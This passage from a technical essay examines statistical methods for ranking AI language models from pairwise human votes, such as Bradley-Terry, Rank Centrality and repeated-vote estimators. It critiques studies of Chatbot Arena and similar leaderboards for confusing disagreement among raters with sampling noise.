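Rank Centrality avoids the monotonicity problem when every pair has votes. If i wins a larger share against j, the walker moves from j to i more often and from i to j less often. Both changes reduce the time the walker spends elsewhere between visits to i, so i cannot fall behind a model it led before.

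### When the orders must agree

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true and model i has strength w(i), so that j beats i with probability w(j) / (w(i) + w(j)). Suppose also that the walker's chance of being at each model is proportional to that model's strength. The rate at which it crosses from i to j is then proportional to

w(i) × w(j) / (w(i) + w(j))

Swapping i and j leaves this expression unchanged, so the walker crosses from j to i at the same rate as from i to j. Moves in the two directions cancel for every pair, so the walker's chance of being at each model stays the same from one step to the next. If the walker can get from any model to any other, only one set of long-run shares exists. These shares must therefore be proportional to the Bradley-Terry strengths, as Negahban and colleagues conclude.

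Saaty's method also recovers the true strengths when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In that case, row i of the odds matrix contains w(i), the strength of AI model i, divided by each AI model's strength in turn. Multiplying that row by the list of strengths gives n × w(i), where n is the number of AI models, so the list of strengths is the eigenvector.

With exact win shares, all these methods therefore agree if, for every three models A, B and C, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance of the opposite cycle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. Hamilton and colleagues trace this "product rule" through several fields and show that it leads to the Bradley-Terry model. In the A, B, C population, the first chance is 0.54 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 9.7% and the second is 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.46 = 3.7%, so the methods need not agree.

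If Rank Centrality and Bradley-Terry give different orders, either the Bradley-Terry model is false or there are too few votes. Checking the product rule is more sensitive than comparing orders. If the rule holds, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C. Here the sum is too high by 0.97. With 100 votes per pair, the standard error of that excess is about 0.46, just small enough to reject the model at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 votes per pair, the standard error is 0.15, which leaves no real doubt that the model is false, although the Bradley-Terry lead of B over A is still well within its margin of error.

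Agreement between Bradley-Terry and the eigenvector methods is weaker evidence that the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model than a gap between them is that the votes don't. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes. Bradley-Terry, Rank Centrality and Saaty's method all give a three-way tie, but the votes are far from satisfying the product rule, under which the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. The rule predicts that A gets about 69% of the votes against C, but A gets only 40%.

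A gap also doesn't show why the model is false. Every method described so far would give the same scores whether the pooled table came from four groups with fixed opinions, identical raters voting at random, or a mix of coding and writing prompts.

### How accurate the estimates are

When the Bradley-Terry model is true, Rank Centrality and the maximum-likelihood fit perform about equally well. Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items, each compared with about 60 others. Rank Centrality's error matched that of the maximum-likelihood fit and kept shrinking as they added comparisons per pair. Saaty's method and ranking by share of wins still had some error no matter how many comparisons they added, because each item was compared with only some of the others.

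Real leaderboards collect votes much less evenly. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) covers any connected pattern of comparisons, using a version of the walk that follows pairs with more votes more often. It proves that, for both estimators, the largest error in any score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√λ, where λ, the *algebraic connectivity*, is low when the models fall into groups with few votes between them. The guarantee holds even if someone chooses extra pairs after seeing the early results, as long as the new votes also follow the Bradley-Terry model.

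Yang and Ma illustrated this with real Arena votes on the 30 most-compared models. In one design they kept adding comparisons within fixed groups of three, and in the other they spread the same number across all the models. At 1,650 comparisons, every model had the same number of comparisons in both designs, but λ was about 8 in the first and 95 in the second. Both estimators came closer to their reference scores in the second design, and they performed similarly to each other. Each method's reference scores came from applying that method to votes that had been set aside, so the test measures how well a method reproduces its own scores and can't establish which method's scores are better.

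When Bradley-Terry is false, the ranking from this version of the walk depends on how often each pair is compared. In the A, B, C population, B returns to first place once the A–B pair has less than about 74% as many votes as each of the other two pairs.

An older comparison looks less favourable to random walks. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on 244,978 Chatbot Arena battles among 57 models. When one model beat a second by majority and the second beat a third, the random-walk ranking kept that order in 51% of cases and Bradley-Terry in 77%. The random walk also predicted unseen results less well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.77 against 0.82 for Bradley-Terry. On a second dataset with nearly equal numbers of comparisons per model, the random walk scored 0.88 and Bradley-Terry 0.87.

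Daynauth and colleagues use a walker that follows individual matches and goes to the winner 80% of the time, which is not the Rank Centrality rule. They attribute its poor predictions to pairs with few battles. The result is a good reason to avoid that walk when battles are spread unevenly across pairs, but it provides little evidence about Rank Centrality.

### Weights on opponents, not on raters

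Rank Centrality calculates its weights together with the ranking. Here, beating B counts 5.5 times as much as beating C, and that ratio changes with the votes.

But the weights apply to opponents and pairs of models, and every rater still counts equally. The calculation starts from the pooled table, so if two raters who judged the same pair swapped their votes, no score would change. Computing a separate weight for each rater requires a record of which votes came from the same person.

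In *EigenBench* (2025), language models judge one another's answers, so the raters are also the models being ranked. Their trust scores come from an eigenvector computed from these judgments, and each judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. A model's score can be pictured as the share of time it would serve as judge if each judge handed the job to the model whose answer it liked best. People who vote on Arena are not ranked themselves, so their votes give them no such score.

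Changing the weight of opponents also doesn't reserve any place in the ranking for a minority's preferences. In the A, B, C population, Rank Centrality moves A above B, which is the order 54% of raters prefer and the other 46% oppose. A clearer case has four models, X1, X2, Y1 and Y2. One camp, with 60% of raters, prefers both X models to both Y models, and the other 40% prefer the reverse. Each camp splits evenly over which X model is better and which Y model is better.

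Each X model wins 60% of its votes against each Y model, while the two X models tie with each other, as do the two Y models. The product rule holds exactly, so Bradley-Terry, Rank Centrality and Saaty's method all give scores in the ratio 3:3:2:2. The X models take the top two places, although four in ten raters prefer the Y models. Because the three methods agree perfectly, a publisher who compared them would see no sign that the raters form two camps.

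## Why pooled votes cannot tell disagreement from noise

Bradley-Terry and the eigenvector methods all start from the pooled table, which doesn't show whether a vote is split because people consistently disagree or because each person's choices vary randomly. It also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Either factor can change which models belong at the top, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't reveal them.

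### Two populations with the same table

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations of raters who compare six models, a to f. Every rater has a fixed order of preference and always votes by it. In the first population, 60% of raters have the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% have the reverse order. The second population has ten groups of equal size.

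| Group | Order, best to worst | Group | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c f d e | 6 | a d e f c b |
| 2 | c b d f e a | 7 | a d e f b c |
| 3 | c d a f b e | 8 | b c e f a d |
| 4 | a e b f d c | 9 | b c e f d a |
| 5 | b e d f a c | 10 | a c d f e b |

In both populations, each model wins 60% of its votes against every model later in the alphabet. For example, a beats f in the first population because the larger camp prefers a. In the second, a beats f because every group ranks f fourth and six of the ten groups rank a in their top three.

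With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models from a to f in both cases, with a about 118 Elo points ahead of f. Rank Centrality, PageRank and Saaty's method can't distinguish the populations either, nor can any other method that uses only the pooled table.

Now suppose that each person tries the top three models on the list and keeps the one they like best. In the second population, everyone finds their favourite: a for five groups, b for three and c for two. In the first, 40% of people try the three models they like least. Replacing c with f would give these people their first choice and cost the others nothing, since they would still pick a. But in the second population, nobody puts f in their top three, and the same change would take away the favourite of one person in five. (The 40% who prefer f to all of the top three also exceed the one-third limit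 set by local stability, which a later section explains.)

A third population gives the same table. Its raters are all alike, so there is no group to leave out, and each votes at random with a 60% chance of choosing the model whose name comes first alphabetically.

Linking votes from the same person would distinguish the first two populations. Suppose each rater compares a with b and then e with f. In the first population, everyone who votes for a also votes for e. In the second, only half of those who vote for a also vote for e. *Direct preference optimization*, a way of training a model on people's choices between answers, has the same problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise labels alone can fail to separate hidden subgroups and that richer feedback is necessary. A rater who ranks three answers, for example,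 supplies three linked comparisons.

### What the quality of the fit reveals

Bradley-Terry's poor fit here does not show whether raters disagree, because it fits equally badly in all three populations. It predicts that a beats b 53% of the time and f 66% of the time, although both shares are 60%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that pooled preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model if and only if each model can be given a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two models' numbers. This is another form of the product rule from the previous section. The six-model table breaks the rule, because model a should beat model c at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, but the actual odds are only 1.5.

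The condition can also be understood from how the data arise. If, for a given prompt, knowing the losing answer in a vote doesn't help predict the winning one, the preferences fit Bradley-Terry. Each answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. This condition is likely to fail when someone wrote the better answer by editing the worse one, because each winner then resembles its loser.

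When the condition fails, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry table closest to the real one. Pukdee and colleagues show that "closest" here means the smallest average *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, with more weight on pairs that raters compare more often. Their simulations show that scores can look precise while the predictions stay wrong. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores were close to their target whether or not the data followed Bradley-Terry, but the average error in the predicted win shares was 2.8 percentage points when the model was true and 6.6 points when it was false.

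A good fit is not evidence of agreement either. Bradley-Terry exactly fits the pooled votes of the two camps in the previous section and of these 60 raters, each of whom always votes by a fixed ranking.

| Order | Raters |
|---|---|
| A B C | 20 |
| A C B | 10 |
| B A C | 15 |
| B C A | 5 |
| C A B | 6 |
| C B A | 4 |

A beats B by 36 votes to 24 and C by 45 to 15, and B beats C by 40 to 20. These results exactly match strengths of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, even though everyone who voted against the ranking would vote the same way again.

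### Asking the same rater twice

Even with only two models, pooled votes cannot tell disagreement from noise. Suppose each person votes once and A wins 60% of the votes against B. The data look the same whether every rater has a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B.

Asking each person to vote twice on the same pair distinguishes disagreement from noise. If every rater wavers, choosing A with probability 0.6 each time, then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% choose A twice and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% choose B twice, so 52% repeat their first vote. If the raters are instead divided, each with a fixed preference, all of them repeat it.

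Most real populations will lie somewhere in between. If p is a rater's own chance of choosing A, that rater repeats the first vote with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this over raters, when A wins 60% overall, gives

share who repeat themselves = 0.52 + 2 × (variance of p between raters)

The repeat rate therefore measures how much the raters differ. With only 1,000 raters, its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a repeat rate of 58% would already be good evidence of lasting differences.

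Two votes from each rater still don't show how preferences vary among raters. Suppose that in one population, half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. In another, 36% of raters always choose A and the rest choose it 37.5% of the time. In both populations, A wins 60% of votes and 70% of raters vote the same way both times. A third vote separates the populations slightly, because 37.8% of raters choose A all three times in the first and 39.4% do in the second. Each additional vote per person reveals one more feature of the distribution of preferences, which limits how well anyone can measure strength of preference.

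Some raters may have no preference at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether observed disagreement comes from lasting variation, from answers that a forced choice between two options hides, or from both. If 20% of raters prefer A and the other 80% are indifferent and choose at random, A again wins 60% of votes. The repeat rate is also 60%, which on its own looks like a mild difference in taste. A tie button would help if indifferent raters used it.

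### Majority and average utility

Even if we know which raters prefer A and which prefer B, we don't know how strong those preferences are. *Average utility*, the mean of how much each rater values a model, depends on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, so it can be higher for the model that loses the vote.

Measure each rater's utility for a model on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that every rater votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. The chance of voting for A is then

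1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

The *inverse temperature* β controls how consistently people vote for what they prefer. At β = 10, a rater who values A 0.1 more than B votes for A 73% of the time.

| Share of raters | Preferred model | Strength of preference | Chance of voting for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | A | 0.2 | 88.1% |
| 30% | B | 0.6 | 0.2% |

A wins 0.7 × 88.1% + 0.3 × 0.2%, or about 62% of the votes. But B's average utility is 0.04 higher, because the first group's preference for A contributes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the average, while the second group's preference for B contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. We can't infer this from the vote share alone, because A would win the same 62% if every rater preferred it by 0.048, and A would then have the higher average utility.

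If the same groups voted less consistently, B would win the pooled vote. This happens whenever β is below about 3.5, and at β = 1, A gets only 49% of the votes. A stronger preference noticeably raises the chance that a wavering voter picks the model they prefer, but even doubling the preference barely changes the vote of someone already nearly certain to pick it. The random variation that leaderboard designers usually want to average away is therefore the only information in these votes about how strong the preferences are.

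The formula assumes that people vote more consistently when they care more, which isn't always true. A rater may reject every answer that contains an emoji but hardly mind reading one. The formula would treat this small but consistent dislike as a strong preference, and more votes from the rater wouldn't correct the error.

### The limit with one vote per rater

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a ranking can lose in this way. They define a rule's *distortion* as the highest average utility of any model divided by the average utility of the model the rule chooses, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best model. If each rater votes once and there are many models to choose from, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

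(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This limit is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. It holds even with infinitely many raters.

The proof uses a population in which a few people strongly prefer one special model. At β = 10, let 4.8% of raters value this model at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value it at 0 and every other model at 0.01. Almost everyone in the small group votes for the special model, and slightly more than half of the large group's votes go against it. These effects cancel, so every pair of models ties at 50%. The special model's average utility is 0.048, about five times the others' 0.0095. But the pooled votes look like coin tosses, so no rule can do better than picking a model at random, which with 100 models has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the special one.

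If raters vote more than once, a rule could in principle find the special model from the links between one person's votes, but ordinary rules don't use those links. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any rule that seldom picks a *Condorcet loser*, a model that loses to every other model by majority vote. They adjust the population slightly so that the special model narrowly loses every contest. The limit applies to the Borda rule, and also to a Bradley-Terry ranking with equal numbers of votes per pair, because it gives the same order.

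Borda can do worse than the limit. Its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 25 at β = 10, and for large β it is at least about β. A rule that chooses models by lottery, covered in a later section, reaches the limit exactly.

Gölz and colleagues apply these results to Chatbot Arena by treating each combination of a user and a prompt as a separate rater. Another model on the list could then give people several times the average utility of the top-ranked one. They add that this ratio has no upper limit for some uneven ways of pairing models, which worries them because the site shows new and leading models more often. Arena's reweighting, which gives every pair the same total weight, should protect against that problem.

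These are worst cases, and the one in the proof is rather strange, since 95% of its raters hardly care which model they get. Nobody knows β for Arena's users. The result rules out a guarantee that Arena's top model is a good choice as long as each person's votes remain unlinked, but it doesn't show that the model is a poor one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for training by proving that a system can't learn people's average reward from anonymous preferences.

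### How many repeated votes are enough

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) answers how many votes per person are enough, if one is too few, for a simple design. A site draws many *contexts*, each consisting of one user and one task. In each context, the user compares the same two models d times. The goal is to rank the models by average utility, and the method must work for every population in which neighbouring models differ by at least some minimum gap.

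The design assumes that the d votes are independent once the context is fixed, and that β is known and the same for everyone. Independence is hard to achieve with people, because a rater who chose A on a whim may remember it and choose A again. Gölz and colleagues note that a person's answers to the same question can be perfectly correlated. Using fresh answers from both models and leaving a few days between votes would help. Repeated votes are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, and those weren't repeats of one comparison.

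The naive estimate takes each rater's share of votes for A, converts it to log-odds and divides by β to get a utility difference. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, it sets any difference above 1 to 1 and any below −1 to −1, then averages over raters. If a rater's true difference is 1, chance can therefore push the estimate down but not up, which makes the average too low by an amount proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of votes per rater. Adding raters doesn't remove this error, because it has the same direction for all of them. The number of votes needed per rater therefore grows at least as fast as the square of 1/gap, so halving the gap multiplies it by about four or more.

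In the 70–30 example, the naive estimate puts B ahead with ten or more votes per rater, which is correct but lucky. With ten votes each, most of the minority choose B every time, so the estimate of their preference averages about 0.98 instead of 0.6. If they preferred B by only 0.4, A would have the higher average utility, by 0.02, but the naive estimate with 20 votes per rater would still put B ahead, by 0.048.

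**The harmonic correction.** A better method replaces the log-odds with a difference of harmonic numbers. If A wins w of a rater's d votes, the estimated utility difference is

(H(w) − H(d − w)) / β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

For nine wins in ten, the log-odds are 2.20 and the harmonic version is 1.83. For ten wins in ten, the log-odds are infinite, but the harmonic version is 2.93, so it needs no cut-off.

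The correction works because log-odds can be written as an infinite series:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²) / 2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³) / 3 + …

The chance that A wins two votes in a row is p², the chance that it wins three is p³, and so on. This means d votes contain information about the first d terms of the series. On average, the harmonic formula gives exactly the sum of those terms. Its only bias comes from leaving out the later terms, whose sum shrinks exponentially as d grows.

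It can still take a while. This is what the corrected estimate gives for the 70–30 example with unlimited raters.

| Votes per rater | Estimated average utility of A minus B |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.023 |
| 6 | +0.046 |
| 30 | +0.022 |
| 70 | just above 0 |
| 71 | −0.0003 |
| 200 | −0.023 |
| 1,000 | −0.039 |
| True value | −0.040 |

The estimated lead has the right sign once each rater casts at least 71 votes. With fewer votes, the method underestimates the minority's strong preference. At ten votes each, the estimated difference can't exceed 0.29 for any rater, which is half the minority's true value. The first few repeat votes make the result worse. They raise the estimate for each minority rater more than for each majority rater, but the majority has more than twice as many raters, so A's estimated lead grows. At 71 votes each, the estimated lead is so small that confirming it at the usual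 95% level would take more than four million raters. At 200 votes each, it would take about 850.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of votes the harmonic method needs from each rater grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap. At β = 1, a gap of 0.04 requires at most 24 votes per rater, and halving the gap adds about two. But the constants depend heavily on β. At β = 10, the same formula gives about 300,000 votes, because it must cover raters who choose one of the two models only once in 22,000 votes.

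No method can improve on logarithmic growth. The chance that a rater gives A exactly w wins in d votes is a polynomial in p of degree d, so the distribution of results over all raters depends only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p to the power d. Log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so two populations can match in all d averages and still have opposite average utilities. The repeated-vote test above showed a simple case, where only a third vote could separate two different populations. Aiyer and Shao construct such pairs for every d and show that the gap between them shrinks no faster than exponentially. For a gap of 0.04 at β = 10, this proof shows only that one or two votes per rater are too few, so the number needed could still be anywhere between that and 300,000.

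Another of their methods asks each rater for a random number of votes. Most people vote once or twice, and the method gives longer runs extra weight to make up for how few there are. The average number of votes per rater stays the same however small the gap is, although a few people still have to vote many times. The estimate is noisier, so the site needs more raters.

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on simulated votes at β = 1. They also tested a method that corrects the naive estimate with a precomputed lookup table. One set of tests used five invented models and a population with strongly opposed preferences. The table below gives the smallest number of votes per context they tried that produced the right order with unlimited contexts.

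| Smallest gap between models | Naive | Lookup table | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 |

The random method had the same maximum as the harmonic one but never averaged more than 2.24 votes per context. With a gap of 0.015 and 32 votes per context, the naive method got the order wrong in all 4,000 simulations, even with ten million contexts. The harmonic method got it right in 99.85% of simulations with 100,000 contexts.

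In another test, Aiyer and Shao sorted the prompts from Arena's July 2025 release into 30 clusters and fitted Bradley-Terry scores within each. They used those scores to build utilities for five real models, with a gap of 0.005. With the clusters in their real proportions, even the naive method needed only one vote per context. One vote stopped being enough only after they had shifted the proportions at least 90% of the way towards a mix designed to make the naive method fail. That method then needed 96 votes, while the harmonic method needed four.

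This result is mildly reassuring for Arena, but the test was an easy one. The clusters capture differences between prompts rather than between people. At β = 1, even a rater with the strongest possible preference votes for the preferred model only 73% of the time, so vote shares follow average utility closely. The pooled vote in the 70–30 example likewise favours the right model at β = 1 but the wrong one at β = 10.

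## Checking real vote data for disagreement

The most direct way to separate disagreement from noise is to have the same people vote twice on the same pair, but leaderboard publishers rarely have such votes. They usually have labels, such as the prompt's language or topic, the session, or the rater's age, which an analyst can use to look for groups of votes that rank the models in a different order. Small groups also differ by chance, so every comparison needs an estimate of how large those chance differences are.

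### Four checks

**Fitting a ranking to each group.** The analyst splits the votes by a label, fits a Bradley-Terry ranking to each part and compares the scores. If the groups have plenty of votes and nearly the same scores, they largely agree, although groups defined by another label might not. Different scores are only weak evidence of disagreement at this stage, because they can arise by chance. Suppose two groups are both evenly split between models A and B. In samples of 100 votes from each group, A's share will still differ by almost 6 percentage points on average.

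To test whether a group's votes follow a different pattern, the analyst sets aside perhaps a fifth of each group's votes before fitting, then compares how well the group's own ranking and the pooled ranking predict them. It is safest to set aside whole sessions, so that no session's votes are used for both fitting and testing. A common measure is *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the ranking gave to the actual winner. Lower is better, and a ranking that gives every model a 50% chance scores 0.693. If the group's ranking predicts better, the group's votes do follow a different pattern. If the pooled ranking predicts better, the group either has no pattern of its own or has too few votes to show one.

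This check needs many votes. Suppose a group's preferences differ from the pooled ones, on average, by as much as a 60% chance of winning differs from 50%. Knowing the group's true preferences would then lower the log loss by 0.020. But each fitted score adds about 1/(2n) to the log loss on new votes, where n is the number of votes in the fit, and a ranking of 52 models has 51 free scores. The group's own ranking therefore predicts better than the pooled one only with more than about 1,270 votes. With fewer votes, scores between the group's own and the pooled ones usually predict better than either.

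**Comparison with random groups of the same size.** The analyst draws random groups that have as many votes on each pair as the real group, and fits them in the same way. A few hundred draws show how much a group of that size differs from the pooled ranking by chance. If the real group differs no more than that, there is no evidence that its label matters. If it differs more than nearly all the random groups, the label matters, but the reason may be that the group writes different prompts. For example, Spanish speakers might ask for more creative writing than English speakers. Drawing random groups that also match the real group's mix of topics removes this explanation.

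The analyst splits each group's votes in half, fits a ranking to each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. If the correlation is r, a ranking from all the group's votes should correlate at about 2r / (1 + r) with one from a fresh sample of the same size. The square root of 2r / (1 + r) is roughly the highest correlation the group's ranking could show with a precise overall ranking, even if its raters agreed with everyone else.

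For example, if the halves correlate at 0.3, the ceiling is 0.68. A correlation of 0.68 with the overall ranking is no sign of disagreement, but a correlation of 0.2 is a strong sign of it. If the halves do not correlate at all, the group's ranking is mostly noise, and comparing it with other rankings is pointless.

A group can pass all four checks because of what its members ask for or how well the models handle their language, rather than because they judge responses differently. Distinguishing these causes requires repeated votes or showing the same prompts to different raters.

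### Languages and topics on Arena

Moondra and colleagues ran versions of some of these checks on Arena's July 2025 release. They fitted one ranking to 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, then fitted 388 more to smaller sets of votes, most defined by language, language family, one of ten task types, or a combination. They conclude that the single ranking is "largely misleading" because it mixes groups with consistent but conflicting preferences. Several of their numbers would look much the same even if no such groups existed.

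One measure of disagreement is the share of decisive votes that cancel out, with each vote for A over B matched by one for B over A. The paper reports 72.28% in its text and nearly two-thirds in its abstract. But if A wins 60 votes out of 100, the 40 votes for B cancel 40 of A's, so 80% of the votes cancel. This happens whether the raters form two opposing camps or each choose A with probability 0.6. A share of 72% corresponds to an average majority of 64% across pairs. A rough calculation from the paper's scores suggests that 70% to 75% of votes would cancel even if all raters voted with the same probabilities, those implied by the global ranking. The cancelled votes are therefore not evidence of lasting differences between raters.

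Moondra and colleagues also report that the top 50 models are almost indistinguishable. In May 2026, 50 points separated the first and 50th models on Arena's website, which they convert to a 53% chance that the first model beats the 50th. Their conversion uses powers of e, but Arena's scale uses powers of 10, so the correct figure is 57%.

The gap is much larger in the paper's own fit, where 268 points separate the first and 50th of 52 models. On the usual scale, this gives the first an 82% chance of beating the 50th. The paper's conversion would make it 66%, but that can't be right for these scores. Under that conversion, a 70% chance requires a gap of 339 points, and the first and last models are only 277 points apart. Yet Moondra and colleagues find that the global ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in 10.3% of votes. They present 10.3% as a poor result, but it is low partly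 because, as they acknowledge, Arena often pairs models of similar rank, and an accurate ranking can't give either model a high chance of winning those votes.

The spread between a ranking's highest and lowest scores was up to two orders of magnitude wider in groups defined by language than in the global ranking, which Moondra and colleagues interpret as much stronger agreement within a language. However, they included every group with at least 50 votes. Linking all 52 models takes at least 51 votes, so if all of them appear in a group with 50 votes, some remain unconnected. When each compared pair has a single vote and the links form no loops, the scores can match every vote, and the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as they move further apart. The spread then depends mainly on when the software stops. Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian creative writing, where the fit ranked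 four models although no votes connected two of them with the other two.

The prediction test has the same weakness. The language rankings gave the actual winners higher probabilities than the global ranking did, but they were tested on the votes used to fit them. In the extreme case above, a ranking would predict those votes almost perfectly even if the raters had tossed coins, but would do no better than chance on new votes. The same caution applies to the small sets of rankings that the paper proposes, discussed in a later section. Five rankings "cover" over 96% of votes, but a vote counts as covered if it suits any one of the five, and five random orders with wide gaps would cover about 97% of coin tosses.

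Moondra and colleagues included random groups, which had much narrower spreads than the language groups. This would be strong evidence that language matters if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper does not give their size. The ten task groups are mostly large and also had narrow spreads, as one would expect if size explained much of the result. Language may well matter a great deal to which model people prefer, but showing this would take a test on unused votes and random groups matched in size. The public data allow both. Without voter IDs, as Moondra and colleagues concede, the data would still not show whether the raters themselves differ.

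The evidence that rankings differ by topic is firmer. Jung and colleagues sorted the same release into 53 topics and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one, after adjusting the win rates for small samples. The correlations ranged from 0.60 for data processing and analysis to more than 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

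MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in maths, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Its win rate on maths prompts was more than eight standard errors above its win rate on other prompts. Across about 2,800 combinations of model and topic, chance alone would rarely produce any gap larger than four standard errors. MiniMax-M1 therefore does win more often on maths prompts, though this may have more to do with the prompts than with the people who wrote them.

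### Rankings for individual raters

The earlier LMSYS release from 2023 does include user IDs, so models can be ranked separately for each user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this for the 115 of the release's 13,383 users who had cast at least 25 votes. They ranked whichever of the 20 models each user had seen and correlated that ranking with the overall one. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo ratings computed from the same votes, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is actively misleading for most people.

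These users wrote 59 prompts each on average, and the least active wrote 25. With 59 votes on 20 models, each model appears about six times. The table below shows how well such a user's ranking, by share of votes won, would match the true order if everybody had the same preferences. The match depends on how far apart the models are, so the table covers two cases.

| Votes by the user | Correlation if model scores have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points | Correlation if it is 150 points |
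|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 59 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 380 (the most active user) | 0.85 | 0.9 |

Most of the 115 users probably cast fewer than the average of 59 votes, because a few very active users raise it. Even if all users agreed completely, the average correlation would therefore be around 0.5 or 0.6. The Elo result of 0.43 is a little lower, so there may be some real disagreement, but sampling noise accounts for most of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

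The Bradley-Terry result of 0.04 is much lower than noise of this kind would produce. Differences in taste are also hard to accept as the explanation, because Elo ratings from the same votes are clearly related to the overall order. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences that Elo smooths towards the crowd's ranking. But each user's Elo ratings start at 1,000 for every model and use only that user's votes, so other users' votes can't move them towards that ranking.

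A more likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry fits failed because there were so few votes. A model that appears in only two votes has a 50% chance of winning both or losing both, even against equally good models, and in either case it has no finite score. The order among such models depends on details of the software. This may not be the whole explanation, because models that win every vote should still end up near the top. Either way, the 0.04 is poor evidence about what people prefer.

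Gârbacea and colleagues report a narrow confidence interval for each average, but it accounts only for which users were sampled. It does not correct for the noise in each person's ranking, which lowers all the correlations. They also trained neural networks to predict a user's ratings from the topics and style of the user's prompts. On 18 users left out of training, the networks' error was 35% lower than when predicting the average ratings for everyone, or 12% lower with Bradley-Terry scores. This is closer to a proper test, but they chose each network's design using its results on the same 18 people, so the improvement is probably overstated.

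A better check on the same votes would be to split each user's votes in half and test whether two halves from the same person agree more than halves from two different people. They should if people have lasting preferences of their own. Each half would be very noisy, though averages over 115 users could be precise enough to show a difference. But halves from one person also tend to share topics, so a difference would not by itself prove that people's tastes differ.

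Most raters vote too rarely even for this. On a similar leaderboard, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that about 60% of participants had compared models three times or fewer. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95.3% of the total. Leaderboard operators who want to know how their raters differ will usually have to ask them about themselves and study them in groups.

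### Age groups and population weights

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project of the research recruitment company Prolific in which 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or a tie overall and on four narrower measures, such as communication style. The project aimed to recruit similar numbers of people in 22 groups, defined by country and one of age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons.

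The participants made 119,890 judgments, but this total counts each of the five measures separately, so each person compared models about once. The data can therefore show differences between groups but not how consistent any one person is.

Petrova and colleagues fit all the groups together. Each model has a baseline score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and the fit keeps these adjustments small unless the votes clearly support larger ones. Small groups need this compromise between group and pooled rankings. The fit also partly separates the effects of age, ethnicity and politics. If young Democrats like a model, the votes of older Democrats and young Republicans help show whether age or politics is the reason.

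Rankings varied most by raters' age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the older groups and first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

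Some of these shifts are due to chance, because many lower-ranked models have overlapping margins of error and swap places easily. Petrova and colleagues do not report results for random groups or split halves, but the political and ethnic groups are a rough substitute because they are about as large as the age groups. If noise in groups of this size caused most of the shifts, the shifts should be similar for age, politics and ethnicity. The age shifts are about twice as large as the others, so a good part of them is probably real.

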